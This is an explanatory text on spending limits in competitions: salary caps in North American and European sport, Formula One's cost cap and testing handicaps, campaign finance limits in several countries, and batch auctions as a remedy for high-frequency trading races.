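An NFL team can pay a player a signing bonus now and count most of it against the salary cap later. A $20 million bonus on a four-year contract counts as only $5 million a year. Totty and Owens cite earlier research that found that average NFL payrolls were commonly above the cap. But Vrooman points out that the postponed amounts use up room under the cap in later years, so a team can't exceed it indefinitely this way.

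Deferred pay can reduce a luxury tax bill. In December 2023 the Los Angeles Dodgers signed the baseball player Shohei Ohtani for $700 million over ten years, but he agreed to receive $680 million of it after the contract ended. For the luxury tax, the contract counted as about $46 million a year instead of $70 million.

Both methods are legal, but the NBA's Minnesota Timberwolves broke the rules by secretly promising Joe Smith a much larger contract later if he first played on a series of cheap one-year deals. After those seasons, the team could have used the Larry Bird exception to pay him. In 2000 the NBA discovered the agreement, cancelled Smith's contract, fined the team $3.5 million and took away five first-round draft picks, two of which it later returned. An owner who is willing to lose money to win may treat a fine as another expense, but losing draft picks directly reduces the team's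 chances of winning.

### Europe's limits on what clubs can afford

UEFA, European football's governing body, announced its Financial Fair Play rules in 2010, which mainly required clubs in its competitions to break even over three years. Peeters and Szymanski (2014), in *Financial fair play in European football*, explain that this largely stopped owners from paying for players out of their own wealth, as the owners of Chelsea, Manchester City and Paris Saint-Germain had done. Spending on stadiums and youth development was exempt, so owners could still compete by funding those.

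Peeters and Szymanski simulated the top English, French, Italian and Spanish leagues as if UEFA's rule had applied in 2010 or 2011. In the simulation, payrolls fell substantially, both in total and as a share of revenue, and clubs became more profitable. But the established top clubs grew stronger, because smaller clubs could no longer use a rich owner's money to challenge them. The simulation also suggested that a North American salary cap would do far more to even out a season's results, though UEFA had never officially claimed that its rule was meant to do this.

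UEFA introduced a more direct limit in 2022. It caps a club's spending on wages, transfers and agents at a share of its revenue, including profit from selling players. The limit was 90% in 2023–24, 80% the next season and 70% from 2025–26. In November 2025 Premier League clubs voted for a similar rule with a limit of 85%, starting in the 2026–27 season. Clubs that play in UEFA competitions must also meet UEFA's 70% limit.

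These rules may protect clubs from insolvency, but they do little to close the gap between rich and poor clubs. Under a 70% limit, a club with revenue of €800 million can spend €560 million and one with €200 million can spend €140 million, so the richer club can still outspend the other by four to one. A North American-style cap at 70% of the two clubs' average revenue would allow each to spend €350 million, but the poorer club could not afford that without a share of the richer club's income.

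The Premier League clubs also considered and rejected a plan called anchoring, which would have limited every club's spending to a multiple of the television and prize money paid to the lowest-earning club. Like a North American cap, it would have set the same ceiling for all clubs.

### Baseball's lockout

MLB locked out its players on 2 December 2026, the league's website reported in *Without agreement on new CBA, MLB commences lockout* (2026). The players' five-year labour agreement had just expired, and the owners want the next one to include a salary cap.

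AP reports that MLB owners propose a payroll cap of $258.2 million and a floor of $180.2 million from 2028, and would give players half of a defined pool of revenue. According to CBS Sports' *MLB's biggest issues to be solved in the new CBA*, eight teams were above that cap in 2026 and 11 were below the floor. The existing luxury tax applied to payrolls above $244 million, and nine teams exceeded that threshold. The Dodgers and the New York Mets each owed more than $100 million in tax, so the tax had not stopped the richest teams from spending.

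The two sides disagree about whether an equal split would cut pay. The union estimates that players now receive more than 55% of revenue, while the league puts their share at 47%, excluding signing bonuses for amateurs. They also dispute what counts as revenue. If it included all of the $12.9 billion at which AP values the industry, the gap between the two estimates would be about $1 billion a year.

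The league's commissioner, Rob Manfred, says a cap would give teams in small and medium markets a better chance. The 2026 World Series, between Milwaukee and Tampa Bay, gives both sides some support. Both teams had payrolls in the bottom half of the league, but two such teams had not met in the final since 1991. The union's head, Bruce Meyer, says the owners want higher profits and more valuable teams. In CBS News' *With MLB lockout underway, union head accuses owners*, he says the proposal would have prohibited 35 contracts signed since the season ended.

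An MLB spokesman replies in WPXI's *With MLB sticking by salary cap, players counter* that pay has grown more slowly in baseball than in any of the capped leagues. Revenue may have grown faster in those leagues, so the comparison does not show that caps raised pay.

The union has proposed that teams share all media revenue equally, without a salary cap. It would keep the luxury tax, raise its threshold to $300 million in 2027 and add a tax on teams that spend less than half of that, or $150 million. The new tax would press teams to raise low payrolls, as a floor does, but there would be no limit on high ones. No major North American league has tried a floor without a cap, so the studies of past seasons cannot show whether it would work.

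The two sides have met 25 times since May and expect to resume talks in December, but AP does not expect significant progress on financial issues before spring training begins in mid-February. The season is due to open on 24 March 2027. When the owners last proposed a cap, in 1994, the players went on strike for seven and a half months and the league cancelled the World Series.

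## How does Formula One limit spending and testing?

Formula One caps every team's annual spending at the same amount and rations wind-tunnel time and computer simulation, with larger rations for teams lower in the standings. The Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), which governs world motorsport, writes and enforces both limits. There is a good case that the cost cap has restrained spending, but little evidence that it has made the racing closer.

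### What the cost cap covers

Formula One caps most of what a team spends on the car but not what it pays its drivers, whereas North American leagues cap what teams pay their players. The FIA's *Financial Regulations (F1 Teams)* (2026) give three aims for the cap: balanced competition, fairness and financially stable teams. Each team may divide its allowance as it likes between designing, building, testing and racing its cars.

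The cap excludes the pay of drivers and the three highest-paid other staff, so a rich team can still outbid the others for a star driver or a chief designer. It also excludes property, travel to races, staff bonuses up to a limit, and the costs of marketing, legal work, finance and human resources. Engine manufacturers have a separate cap.

Other rules make it harder to hide costs. If a sister company charges a team $1 million for a part worth $3 million, the team must count $3 million. Research counts in the year the team does it, so a team can't postpone the cost as NFL teams do with signing bonuses.

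### From $135 million to $215 million

The cost cap was $145 million in 2021, $140 million in 2022 and $135 million from 2023 to 2025, according to *What is the F1 cost cap and why has it gone up?* (Barretto, 2026), an article on Formula One's website. It rose to $215 million for 2026.

The cap rose by less than these headline figures suggest. Mint's *Williams broke Formula 1's spending limit by £627,000* explains that the $135 million was a base for 21 races, to which the FIA added inflation and $1.8 million for each extra race. The $215 million already covers up to 24 races. Williams's overspend in 2025 was 0.48% of the cap, which implies an actual cap of about £131 million. The FIA converts the new cap to about £170 million, so the cap rose by about 30% in pounds, compared with 59% for the headline figures.

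More costs now count toward the cap. Until 2025, a separate limit let each team spend $36 million on equipment and facilities over any four years. The FIA scrapped that limit and now counts depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life. A machine that costs $10 million and lasts ten years uses up $1 million of the cap each year. Pay for staff who split their time between Formula One and other projects now generally counts in full, with exceptions for work such as supplying engines. But catering and health and safety costs no longer count.

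Barretto describes the overall change as "roughly neutral". That is the sport's own assessment, and it may not hold for every team, because teams with more equipment have more depreciation to count.

### Rationing wind tunnels and simulations

A car's speed depends heavily on how air flows around it. Teams test new shapes on scale models in wind tunnels and with computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which calculates the airflow on a computer. The FIA's *Operational Regulations* (2026) divide the year into six testing periods and set a standard allowance for each. Each team's allowance is the standard one multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the team's place in the constructors' championship, the contest between teams.

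The coefficient is 70% for the team in first place and rises by five percentage points with each lower place, up to 115% for teams in tenth place or lower and for new teams. This is a handicap, a rule that gives weaker contestants a larger allowance.

| Allowance per testing period | Standard (100%) | First place (70%) | Tenth place or lower (115%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind-tunnel runs | 320 | 224 | 368 |
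| Hours with the wind on | 80 | 56 | 92 |
| Hours of tunnel occupancy | 400 | 280 | 460 |
| New shapes simulated by CFD | 2,000 | 1,400 | 2,300 |
| CFD computing, in million units | 6 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

One computing unit is one processor core running at one gigahertz for an hour. The last-placed team's allowance is 64% larger than the first-placed team's. If neither changes place over a full year, the last team can run its wind tunnel for 552 hours and simulate 13,800 new shapes, while the first can run its tunnel for 336 hours and simulate 8,400.

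The previous year's final standings set the coefficients for the first three periods, and the current standings in June set them for the other three. McLaren began 2026 with the tightest limit because it won the 2025 championship, according to The Race's *The aero restrictions each F1 team will face in 2026*. Because the coefficients are updated in June, a team that improves loses part of its advantage within months.

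Teams cannot get around the limits by outsourcing tests, because a contractor's tests count against the team's allowance. But the rules limit how many tests a team runs, so a team with better engineers or a more accurate wind tunnel still learns more from each one. The computing limit covers only the step that solves the airflow equations, which leaves teams free to compete on how well they analyze the results, including with machine learning.

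### Audits and penalties

Each team sends the FIA its financial figures for the calendar year, with a report from its own auditor and declarations signed by senior managers. The FIA's Cost Cap Administration then reviews them. The review for 2025 took almost eight months and found that nine of the 11 teams had complied, according to Primary Ignition's *Williams signs FIA accepted breach agreement on 23 November* (2026). The FIA published the results on 25 November 2026, nearly a year after the spending period ended. Its review of the 2024 figures took seven months.

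If a team makes a reporting error or overspends slightly, the FIA can offer a settlement called an accepted breach agreement. The team admits the breach, accepts the penalty and gives up its right to appeal. A settlement can include a fine, a cut in testing or a lower cap in later years, but not a deduction of championship points. Without a settlement, the case goes to a panel of independent judges, who can deduct points even for a small overspend.

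A larger overspend must go to the panel, which must deduct points from the team in the constructors' championship. The threshold was 5% of the cap for 2025, but the FIA's rules lower it to 2%, or $4.3 million, from 2026. The panel chooses how many points to deduct and does not have to take any from the team's drivers. The deduction applies to the season in which the team overspent, so a decision could change that season's standings long after its last race.

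Below that threshold, the limit works somewhat like a soft cap, except that a team doesn't know the penalty for exceeding it in advance. Fines do not count towards the cap, so a team can pay one without spending less on the car. A cut in testing is more like losing a draft pick in the NBA, because a team cannot buy the testing back.

### Red Bull and Williams

Red Bull overspent in 2021, the cap's first year, when its driver Max Verstappen narrowly won the drivers' championship. Formula 1's *Red Bull enter Agreement with FIA over breach of 2021 Financial Regulations* reports that the team exceeded the £118,036,000 cap by £1,864,000. The FIA announced the breach on 10 October 2022. Verstappen had won that year's championship the day before, according to Formula 1's timeline of the case.

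Williams overspent by less in 2025, and its penalty was lighter.

| | Red Bull, 2021 | Williams, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overspend | £1,864,000 | £627,000 |
| Share of the cap | 1.6% | 0.48% |
| Date of settlement | 26 October 2022 | 23 November 2026 |
| Fine | $7 million | Undisclosed |
| Cut in testing for 12 months | 10% of the allowance | 1.5 percentage points off the coefficient |
| Championship points lost | None | None |

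A 10% cut lowers a championship leader's coefficient from 70% to 63%, which under the current limits would mean 202 wind-tunnel runs per period instead of 224. Williams was ninth with two races of the 2026 season left. If it finishes there, its coefficient for early 2027 will be 108.5% instead of 110%, and it will lose only four of its 352 runs.

The difference in penalties looks larger after accounting for a £1.4 million UK tax credit that Red Bull had not claimed. Sports Illustrated's *Red Bull, FIA Agreement Details Released After F1 Cost Cap Breach* (2022) reports that the credit would have reduced Red Bull's excess to about $500,000. That is roughly 0.4% of the cap, a slightly smaller percentage than Williams's overspend. The FIA found no evidence of bad faith in either case. But it did not publish the size of Williams's fine, so other teams cannot tell how large a fine to expect for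 a small overspend.

In a statement carried by Sky Sport, Williams says the overspend came from the administrative costs of changing its company structure, which it had believed were exempt. The FIA found no evidence that the team gained an advantage. However, the cap limits the total of all non-exempt costs, so if Williams had counted these correctly, it would have had to cut £627,000 elsewhere, possibly from the car.

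BreakingNews.ie (2022) reports that Red Bull overspent by €2.1 million and was fined €6.9 million, more than three times as much. By settling, Red Bull avoided the risk that the panel would deduct points. A team that expects to settle can therefore assume that a small overspend risks its money and testing time, but not a title it has already won.

### Has the racing become closer?

Lap times became more even in 2022. *The Impact of FIA's 2022 Rule Changes on Competitive Balance* (Prince, 2023) compared them with 2021 lap times, adjusting for differences between drivers, tracks and laps. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, fell by 8.8%, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, fell by 6.8%. The slowest laps became faster and most others became slower. Prince found no clear change in the share of total time taken by the fastest fifth of laps, so lap times evened out mainly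 behind the leaders.

Prince credits the car-design rules introduced in 2022 to promote closer racing. The cost cap already applied in 2021, so the study compares two capped seasons. The cap may have contributed, because teams developed their 2022 cars under it, but the lap times do not distinguish its effect from that of the design rules.

In *Ranking-based competitive balance measures in Formula One*, Petróczy and Csató (2026) analysed all 1,125 races from 1950 to 2024. Their basic measure is the number of swaps between neighbouring cars needed to turn the finishing order back into the starting order, as a share of the maximum possible. A higher score means a less predictable race. Suppose four cars start in the order A, B, C, D and finish C, A, D, B. Restoring the starting order takes three swaps out of a possible six, so the race scores 0.5.

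By this measure, races in the last two decades have been less competitive than ever before. A statistical test for changes in the trend identified breaks in 1965, 1981 and 1992, but none near 2021. This is weak evidence about the cap's effect, because the test's default setting requires at least 15% of the seasons, or about 11, on each side of a break, and the data include only four seasons under the cap. A version that required only 5% of the seasons also found no break after 1992, but three or four seasons are too few to establish a trend.

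Breakdowns also distort the measure by dropping fast cars down the order, which raises the score. Cars have become more reliable, so part of the score's long decline reflects fewer breakdowns rather than a wider gap between rich and poor teams.

Straw (2026) writes in *Why F1 is still a game of haves vs have nots* that the biggest teams still lead despite the cap and a more even split of the sport's income. Mercedes dominated the early races of 2026, a year after McLaren won the championship. The testing handicap may help one large team overtake another, but these results do not suggest that it has brought the small teams to the front.

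### Do equal caps protect the leaders?

James Vowles, who runs Williams and previously worked at Mercedes, argues that equal limits preserve the advantage that leading teams bought before 2021. In *Williams team boss fires warning about F1's budget cap*, he says that Mercedes had about $300 million of equipment that Williams lacked, and was keen to accept the limits because it knew they would preserve this lead. Under the old limit of $36 million every four years, Williams would have needed about 33 years to catch up, even if Mercedes had bought nothing more. Williams lacked even basic systems, such as software to manage the production of parts, which Vowles says in GPblog's *Level playing field through the budget cap?* could cost up to tens of millions.

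A variation on the Tullock contest shows when an equal cap has this effect. Suppose a team's chance of winning is its share of the two teams' combined equipment and annual spending. The leader has equipment worth 30 and the challenger has none. Without a cap, the leader spends 200 a year and the challenger 100, so the leader wins 70% of the time. Capping annual spending at 100 lowers that to 57%, but capping it at 20 raises it to 71%, because the equipment then makes up most of the leader's total.

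The 2026 rules partly address Vowles's objection. Depreciation on recent equipment now counts toward a leading team's cap. The FIA also adds back certain early write-offs that teams made between 2023 and 2025, if they still use the equipment. But teams can keep using fully depreciated equipment without it counting toward the cap. A smaller team can now buy more equipment, but the depreciation leaves it less to spend on developing its car. Fakti.bg (2026) reports that Vowles still believes identical limits stop smaller teams from investing enough to catch up.

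Formula One has already allowed unequal spending on engines. New manufacturers could spend an extra $10 million in each of 2023 and 2024 and $5 million in 2025. Manufacturers with weaker engines can now get extra help to develop them. A similar allowance for factory equipment would let smaller teams catch up without removing the cap on annual spending.

Vowles supports that annual cap. He told RaceFans that teams used to spend as much as they could and were "just ratcheting up our budgets relative to each other". He thinks the cap is why teams are becoming sustainable businesses. The Race's *Why F1's divisive 'necessary curveball' is worth fighting for* adds that money from billionaires, carmakers and an energy-drinks company used to inflate budgets until smaller teams closed or saw no point in investing more. The cap gave teams such as Haas and Sauber a better reason to invest.

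Barretto says the engine cap and new engine rules helped bring back Honda and attract Audi and Ford. But Formula One's income was also growing, which would have attracted companies anyway. The cap also doesn't guarantee a profit. For 2025, Primary Ignition reports an operating profit of £166.7 million at Mercedes and a loss of £42.8 million at McLaren, that year's champion.

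## Do limits on campaign spending hold?

Britain has limited what parliamentary candidates may spend since 1883. Research in Britain and Brazil suggests that tighter limits attract more candidates and weaken incumbents. In the United States, the Supreme Court struck down mandatory spending limits in 1976 but upheld limits on what donors may give, and much of the money then moved to parties and outside groups.

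### Why the United States limits gifts but not spending

A spending limit caps a campaign's total spending, while a contribution limit caps only what each donor may give. Under a contribution limit, a candidate who finds more donors can still outspend a rival. If the limit is $1,000 per donor, 20,000 donors can pay for a $20 million campaign.

Congress enacted both kinds of limit in 1974, after the Watergate investigations exposed deals between donors and the Nixon administration. Supreme Court Justice Elena Kagan describes one of these deals in her dissent in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). Nixon told his aides to have dairy producers reaffirm a $2 million campaign pledge before the government announced higher milk subsidies.

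In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court struck down the limits on spending by candidates and by supporters acting independently of them. It reasoned that reaching voters costs money, so a spending limit reduces how much a candidate can say and how many people hear it. It upheld the contribution limit, then $1,000 per candidate per election, because a large gift can buy a political favour and because a donor who has given the maximum can still campaign in other ways.

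The Court also refused to let Congress restrict some speakers in order to strengthen others, an idea it called "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". Congress therefore may not cap campaign advertising on the usual ground for limiting a positional contest, that the rivals' efforts largely cancel out and are wasted. The Court now accepts only the aim of preventing corruption, which it defines narrowly as the exchange of money for official acts. Harvey (2019) argues that the Court's distinction between contributions and spending has little empirical foundation.

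### Public money in return for a limit

*Buckley* did allow voluntary limits. A major-party presidential nominee could take a public grant for the general election if the nominee agreed to spend no more than the grant and to stop raising private money for the campaign. Every major-party nominee from 1976 to 2004 took the grant.

In 2008 John McCain took the grant of $84.1 million. Barack Obama declined it and raised about $745 million across the primaries and the general election. No major-party nominee has taken the grant since. The parallel scheme for primaries had already weakened. George W. Bush turned it down in 2000, and both he and John Kerry did in 2004.

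The grant rose with inflation, but the amount a popular candidate could raise privately rose much faster. A candidate who could raise $300 million would have given up more than $200 million of campaigning by accepting the grant. Like Schelling's whaling ration, the scheme also did nothing to protect candidates who stayed in it from a rival who left.

### Where the money went

Before 2002, US parties could collect unlimited donations for purposes such as party-building, and they used some of this money for advertisements that helped their candidates. Congress banned such donations to national parties in 2002. In 2010 the Supreme Court allowed companies and unions to spend freely on independent campaigning, and an appeals court allowed groups that only spend independently to accept unlimited donations. These groups are called super PACs, after political action committees (PACs), which raise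 and spend money for elections. In the 2024 election cycle, PACs of all kinds raised more than $15.7 billion, while parties raised $2.7 billion.

Contribution limits may also encourage new groups to form. In *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation*, Drazen, Limão and Stratmann found that the number of PACs rose in US states that limited PAC contributions, except where the limits were very strict. In their model, a moderate limit strengthens a lobby's bargaining position with a politician, which makes lobbying more profitable.

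A complete ban on direct gifts to politicians can reduce lobbyists' influence less than a moderate limit does. *Soft Money and Campaign Finance Reform* (Pastine and Pastine, 2013) models two lobbyists who can give to a politician directly or, less effectively, to a group that supports him. The politician already prefers one lobbyist's policy, so the other has to give more to change his mind. A moderate limit forces only the lobbyist who has to give more to use the less effective route. A ban forces both to use it, and the extra cost is proportionally greater for the lobbyist whose policy the politician prefers, so money may change his decision more often than under a moderate limit.

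### The 2026 ruling on party spending

Until 2026, US law also limited what a party could spend in coordination with its candidates, for example on an advertisement it planned with a candidate's campaign. A national party could spend up to $130,600 with a House candidate and up to about $4.1 million with a Senate candidate, depending on the state. On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down these limits by six votes to three, overruling its 2001 decision.

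The limits were meant to stop donors from using parties to get around the cap on gifts to candidates, now $7,000 for a primary and general election together. Kagan's dissent describes how they could now do it. A donor writes one cheque for $551,300 to a joint fund. The fund stays within the legal limits by giving $7,000 to the candidate, $44,300 to the national party and $10,000 to each of 50 state parties. The state parties pass their shares to the national party, which may now use all the money it receives to pay the candidate's bills. The candidate can therefore benefit from almost 80 times the direct limit.

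In the majority opinion, Justice Brett Kavanaugh replies that it is already illegal to direct a gift to a candidate through a party, and that disclosure rules help expose such arrangements. He adds that most states largely leave coordinated party spending unlimited, without evidence of corruption. Kagan objects that donors don't need to give instructions, because everyone involved understands where the money will go.

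In its briefing *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), the law firm Covington expects the ruling to shift power over campaign spending toward the parties. The limits on gifts to candidates and parties remain, as do those on coordinated spending by outside groups.

### Brazil's limits on candidates for mayor

Brazil introduced spending limits in 2015, after a corruption investigation found that politicians had diverted public money to their campaigns. For the 2016 elections, a candidate for mayor could spend R$100,000 or 70% of the most that any candidate had spent in the same municipality in 2012, whichever was higher. The authorities then adjusted the two figures for inflation over different periods, so the limit was about R$108,000 in municipalities where the top spender in 2012 had spent just under R$142,857, and about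 R$134,000 where the top spender had spent just over that.

*Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2017) compared municipalities on either side of this line, which had been similar in 2012. The highest-spending candidate spent about R$85,000 under the lower limit and R$95,000 under the higher one. Average spending per candidate was also lower under the lower limit, but total spending was not clearly different. The lower limit attracted 0.26 more candidates per race (about 9%), and their spending partly offset what the others saved. Extra bidders can have the same effect in Che and Gale's lobbying auction.

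Among mayors who could stand again, 23% were re-elected under the lower spending limit. Under the higher limit, the re-election rate was 11 percentage points higher and the average candidate was about 40% wealthier. Incumbents also spent about R$10,000 more, while their challengers' combined spending hardly changed.

Candidates under the lower limit were more likely to have a Facebook page and posted more often. The researchers found no sign that candidates hid spending as in-kind donations or that parties spent more on their behalf. Brazil made both difficult by requiring candidates to use a dedicated bank account and report each transaction within 72 hours, and by counting party spending on a candidate toward the limit. The penalty for overspending was a fine of five to ten times the excess and an eight-year ban from office.

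The law coincided with a ban on company donations, and the effects were concentrated in places that had relied less on such donations. Finan, one of the researchers, says in International Business Times' *Capping Spending Makes Elections More Competitive, Study Says* that he hesitates to apply the results elsewhere because of Brazil's political turmoil in 2016. The published version (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2022) also reports no significant short-run improvement in education or health from closer elections.

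### Britain's limits since 1883

After an unusually expensive and corrupt election in 1880, Britain's Corrupt and Illegal Practices Prevention Act limited how much each candidate could spend. The limit was a fixed sum plus an amount per voter, with higher rates in rural "county" seats than in urban "borough" ones. Parliament changed the rates 12 times between 1885 and 2010, sometimes by different amounts for the two types of seat.

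*How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Electoral Competition?* (Fouirnaies, 2016) uses those differences to estimate the limits' effects. Fouirnaies collected spending data on more than 58,000 candidates and compared how county and borough seats changed after each reform, adjusting for the number of voters. Raising the limit by £100,000, in 2018 prices, increased the average campaign's cost by £43,000 and reduced the number of candidates by 0.3. It also raised incumbents' shares of spending and votes by about 10 to 15 percentage points, and the share of upper-class candidates by 10 points.

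These figures describe a very large change, because the average limit over the period was only about £38,000. If the effects are proportional, a £10,000 increase would raise an incumbent's vote share by 1 to 1.5 points. The method assumes that no other political change at the time of each reform affected county and borough seats differently. The published article, *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?* (2020), extends the data to 2019 and again finds that higher limits make elections less competitive. Most of the extra money went on advertising, which mainly disadvantaged Labour candidates.

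The limits are now far above what many candidates spend. CEPR, a network of economists, reports that average spending fell from 75% of the limit in 1885–1911 to about a third in recent elections. This is partly because campaigning moved to the national parties, whose general spending had no limit until 2000. The Conservatives and Labour each spent more than £25 million on the 1997 election.

Parliament extended the limits to national parties and outside campaigners in 2000. At the 2024 general election, a party could spend £54,010 for each seat it contested, or about £34 million for all 632 seats in Great Britain. A candidate in a county seat with 70,000 voters could spend £19,790 during the final weeks of the campaign.

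### When a limit protects the incumbent

Critics argue that spending limits protect incumbents, whom voters already know. *Incumbency advantage and political campaign spending limits* (Pastine and Pastine, 2012) shows that the effect depends on how strict the limit is. The paper models a campaign as an all-pay auction in which the incumbent starts with an advantage among voters and may raise money more easily. The challenger may gain more from each unit spent, because voters know less about a newcomer.

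Suppose the incumbent's initial advantage is worth 20 units of spending, and each unit the challenger spends has the same effect as 1.5 units from the incumbent. The challenger would spend up to 100 units to win. The incumbent raises money at half the cost and would spend up to 200. The table applies the model to these numbers. "Strength" is spending multiplied by its effectiveness, plus any initial advantage.

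| Limit on each candidate | Challenger's greatest strength | Incumbent's greatest strength | Incumbent's chance of winning | Expected total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 220 | 63% | 93 |
| 100 | 150 | 120 | 17% | 97 |
| 30 | 45 | 50 | 97% | 22 |

A limit of 100 removes the incumbent's fundraising advantage and leaves the challenger's spending more effective. Total spending rises slightly because the challenger no longer has a reason to give up. With a limit below 40, the challenger cannot spend enough to overcome the incumbent's initial advantage. The swings are this large because the stronger campaign always wins in the model, whereas real elections also depend on other factors.

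In this model, a limit can help the challenger only if the challenger's spending is more effective. Brazil does not fit that condition well. Avis and colleagues estimate that incumbents there would usually win if everybody spent the same amount, yet lower limits still hurt them. Their own model, a form of Tullock contest, gives incumbents no advantage independent of spending. In its simulations, cutting the limit from R$100,000 to R$25,000 lowers the incumbent's vote share by 14 points, and the effect does not reverse at strict limits. The Brazilian comparison cannot show which model is right about very strict limits, because the two limits it compares differ by only about a quarter.

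### Why limits lasted in some countries

Controlling political broadcasting makes a spending limit easier to keep. Britain bans paid political advertising on television and radio and gives parties free slots instead. Brazil also provides free airtime, although candidates pay to produce their advertisements. Candidates in both countries therefore don't need to raise money for airtime, a major expense in the United States. But Canada has limited election spending since 1974 while allowing parties to buy airtime, so a ban on paid broadcasts is not essential. Such a ban also doesn't cover online campaigning, which Brazilian candidates turned to.

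Whether a limit covers outside groups matters more. Britain and Canada limit what these groups spend, and Brazil had no PACs for donors to turn to. If outside groups can spend freely, a limit on candidates mainly changes who pays for the advertisements.

Courts decide whether a country can limit campaign spending by outside groups and individuals, and protection for free speech does not by itself rule out limits. In 1998 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain's £5 limit on what an individual could spend campaigning for or against a candidate, and Parliament replaced it with a higher one. The same court upheld Britain's ban on paid political broadcasts in 2013, by nine votes to eight. Canada's Supreme Court upheld limits on outside groups in 2004. The European and Canadian judges accepted fairness between competing voices as a reason to restrict spending, a reason the US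 Supreme Court has rejected since *Buckley*.

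## Can trading rules end a race for speed?

When public news changes what a share is worth, trading firms race to buy or sell at the old price before others can withdraw their offers. The profit from winning this race is called latency arbitrage. Exchanges could remove most of the reward for speed by collecting orders over a short interval and filling them together. Few have done so, partly because they earn money by selling faster access.

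### How a firm picks off a stale quote

Most stock exchanges use a continuous order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A new order trades at once if it matches an offer on the list, and otherwise joins the list. The exchange processes messages one at a time as they arrive, and at each price the oldest offer trades first.

Many of the offers come from market makers, firms that stand ready both to buy and to sell. Suppose a share is worth $100, and a market maker offers to buy 1,000 shares at $99.99 and to sell 1,000 at $100.01. The gap between the two prices is called the spread. Each time an investor trades a share at either price, the market maker earns one cent.

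News then raises the share's value to $100.10, so the offer to sell at $100.01 is stale. The market maker sends a message to cancel it, while other fast firms, known as snipers, send orders to buy. If a sniper's order arrives first, the sniper gains 9 cents a share, or $90, and the market maker loses the same amount.

The news is often a price change somewhere else. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) gives the example of a contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades in Chicago. A large enough move in its price starts races around the world in every closely related asset. US shares also trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so a price change on one can leave stale quotes on all the others.

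### Why more competition does not remove the prize

Competition normally eliminates an easy profit, but competition among snipers only determines who gets it. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) traces the problem to the design of the order book. Because the exchange processes messages one at a time, some firm's message is always first, even if every firm sees the news at the same instant and has the same equipment.

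Suppose ten firms are equally fast, and one of them, the market maker, posts quotes while the other nine snipe. Chance decides whose message the exchange processes first, so the market maker cancels its quotes in time one time in ten and loses $81 on average. Each sniper expects to gain $9. No firm will post quotes unless that pays as well as sniping, so the market maker has to earn $90 from ordinary investors between one piece of news and the next. At one cent a share, investors must trade 9,000 shares in that time. If they trade fewer, the market maker needs a wider spread.

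With 20 firms, the market maker loses $85.50 on average and each sniper gains $4.50 on average, so investors still have to pay $90. Adding competitors shrinks each firm's share of the prize without reducing the total.

A sniper that becomes slightly faster than everyone else wins every race instead of one in ten, which raises its expected gain from $9 to $90. Its rivals then have to match its speed or give up. Once they match it, each firm has the same chance of winning as before but higher costs, like Frank's job candidates after they all buy better suits.

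Budish and colleagues found this pattern in detailed exchange data. Prices of closely related assets normally move together, but over the shortest intervals the correlation disappears, because one price changes before the other. Competition had raised the speed a firm needed to capture the resulting opportunities, without making them smaller or rarer. They estimated that the opportunities in just one pair, S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index, were worth about $75 million a year.

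Firms have competed for such profits with microwave links, undersea cables and equipment on exchange rooftops. They once measured their leads in milliseconds (thousandths of a second), but by 2021 they were using microseconds (millionths) and even nanoseconds (billionths).

### What changes when orders wait for an auction

A frequent batch auction collects orders over a short interval and clears them together at one price. Budish and colleagues suggest holding one every tenth of a second. Traders cannot see one another's new orders before the auction, and an order gains no advantage by arriving early in the interval.

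*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) illustrates how such an auction sets its price. Buyers want 20 shares at 10.00 Taiwan dollars and more at lower prices. Sellers offer 50 shares at 10.00 and more at higher prices. Supply and demand meet at 10.00, so 20 shares trade at that price and 30 remain unsold. The exchange also needs a rule for dividing the 20 shares among the sellers, such as filling the same proportion of each order.

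Now suppose the news about the $100 share arrives halfway through a 100-millisecond interval. The market maker has 50 milliseconds to cancel its stale offer, which is plenty of time for a computer. Even if the market maker fails to cancel, a sniper can no longer win by arriving first. A sniper that bids $100.05 loses to one that bids $100.06, so the snipers push the price up to about $100.10 and the market maker loses almost nothing.

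With auctions every 100 milliseconds, a firm with a lead of 100 microseconds benefits only if news arrives in the last 100 microseconds before an auction, when the firm can still act and its slower rivals cannot. That is a thousandth of the interval, so if news is equally likely to arrive at any moment, a lead that was worth $90 each time in the continuous market is worth an average of 9 cents. When news arrives earlier in the interval, firms have to compete on price.

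### How long should the interval be?

A very short interval preserves some of the value of speed. If auctions ran every millisecond, a lead of 100 microseconds would matter a tenth of the time. Short intervals also make it more likely that only one sniper reaches a given auction and, with no rival bidding, can still buy at the stale price. *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (Haas, Khapko and Zoican, 2020) finds that when intervals are short, faster trading helps investors because it brings more snipers into each auction to compete with one another. A longer interval has the same benefit. Even with short intervals, snipers in the paper's model earn less than in continuous trading.

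Long intervals between auctions also have drawbacks. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) points out that traders see no firm quotes before an auction and have to wait to learn whether their orders have succeeded. Prices take longer to reflect news because they cannot change between auctions. Market makers may have to hold unwanted shares for longer, and they will charge investors for that risk. If an auction divides the available shares among unfilled orders in proportion to their size, traders may ask for more than they want.

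Evidence from the Taiwan Stock Exchange suggests that longer waits between auctions can make a market work less well. Between 2010 and 2014, the exchange shortened the time between its auctions in four steps, from 25 seconds to five. *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) reports that overall efficiency, liquidity (how cheaply and easily people can trade) and stability improved. But waiting may be useful in a crisis. Jagannathan (2019) finds that holding auctions only once a minute makes share-price crashes significantly less severe.

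The waits in Budish and colleagues' proposal are much shorter than either of these. An order that arrives at a random moment would wait 50 milliseconds on average. That delay hardly matters to someone saving for retirement, but it could matter to a firm that buys shares in an auction and has to offset the risk in another market that trades continuously.

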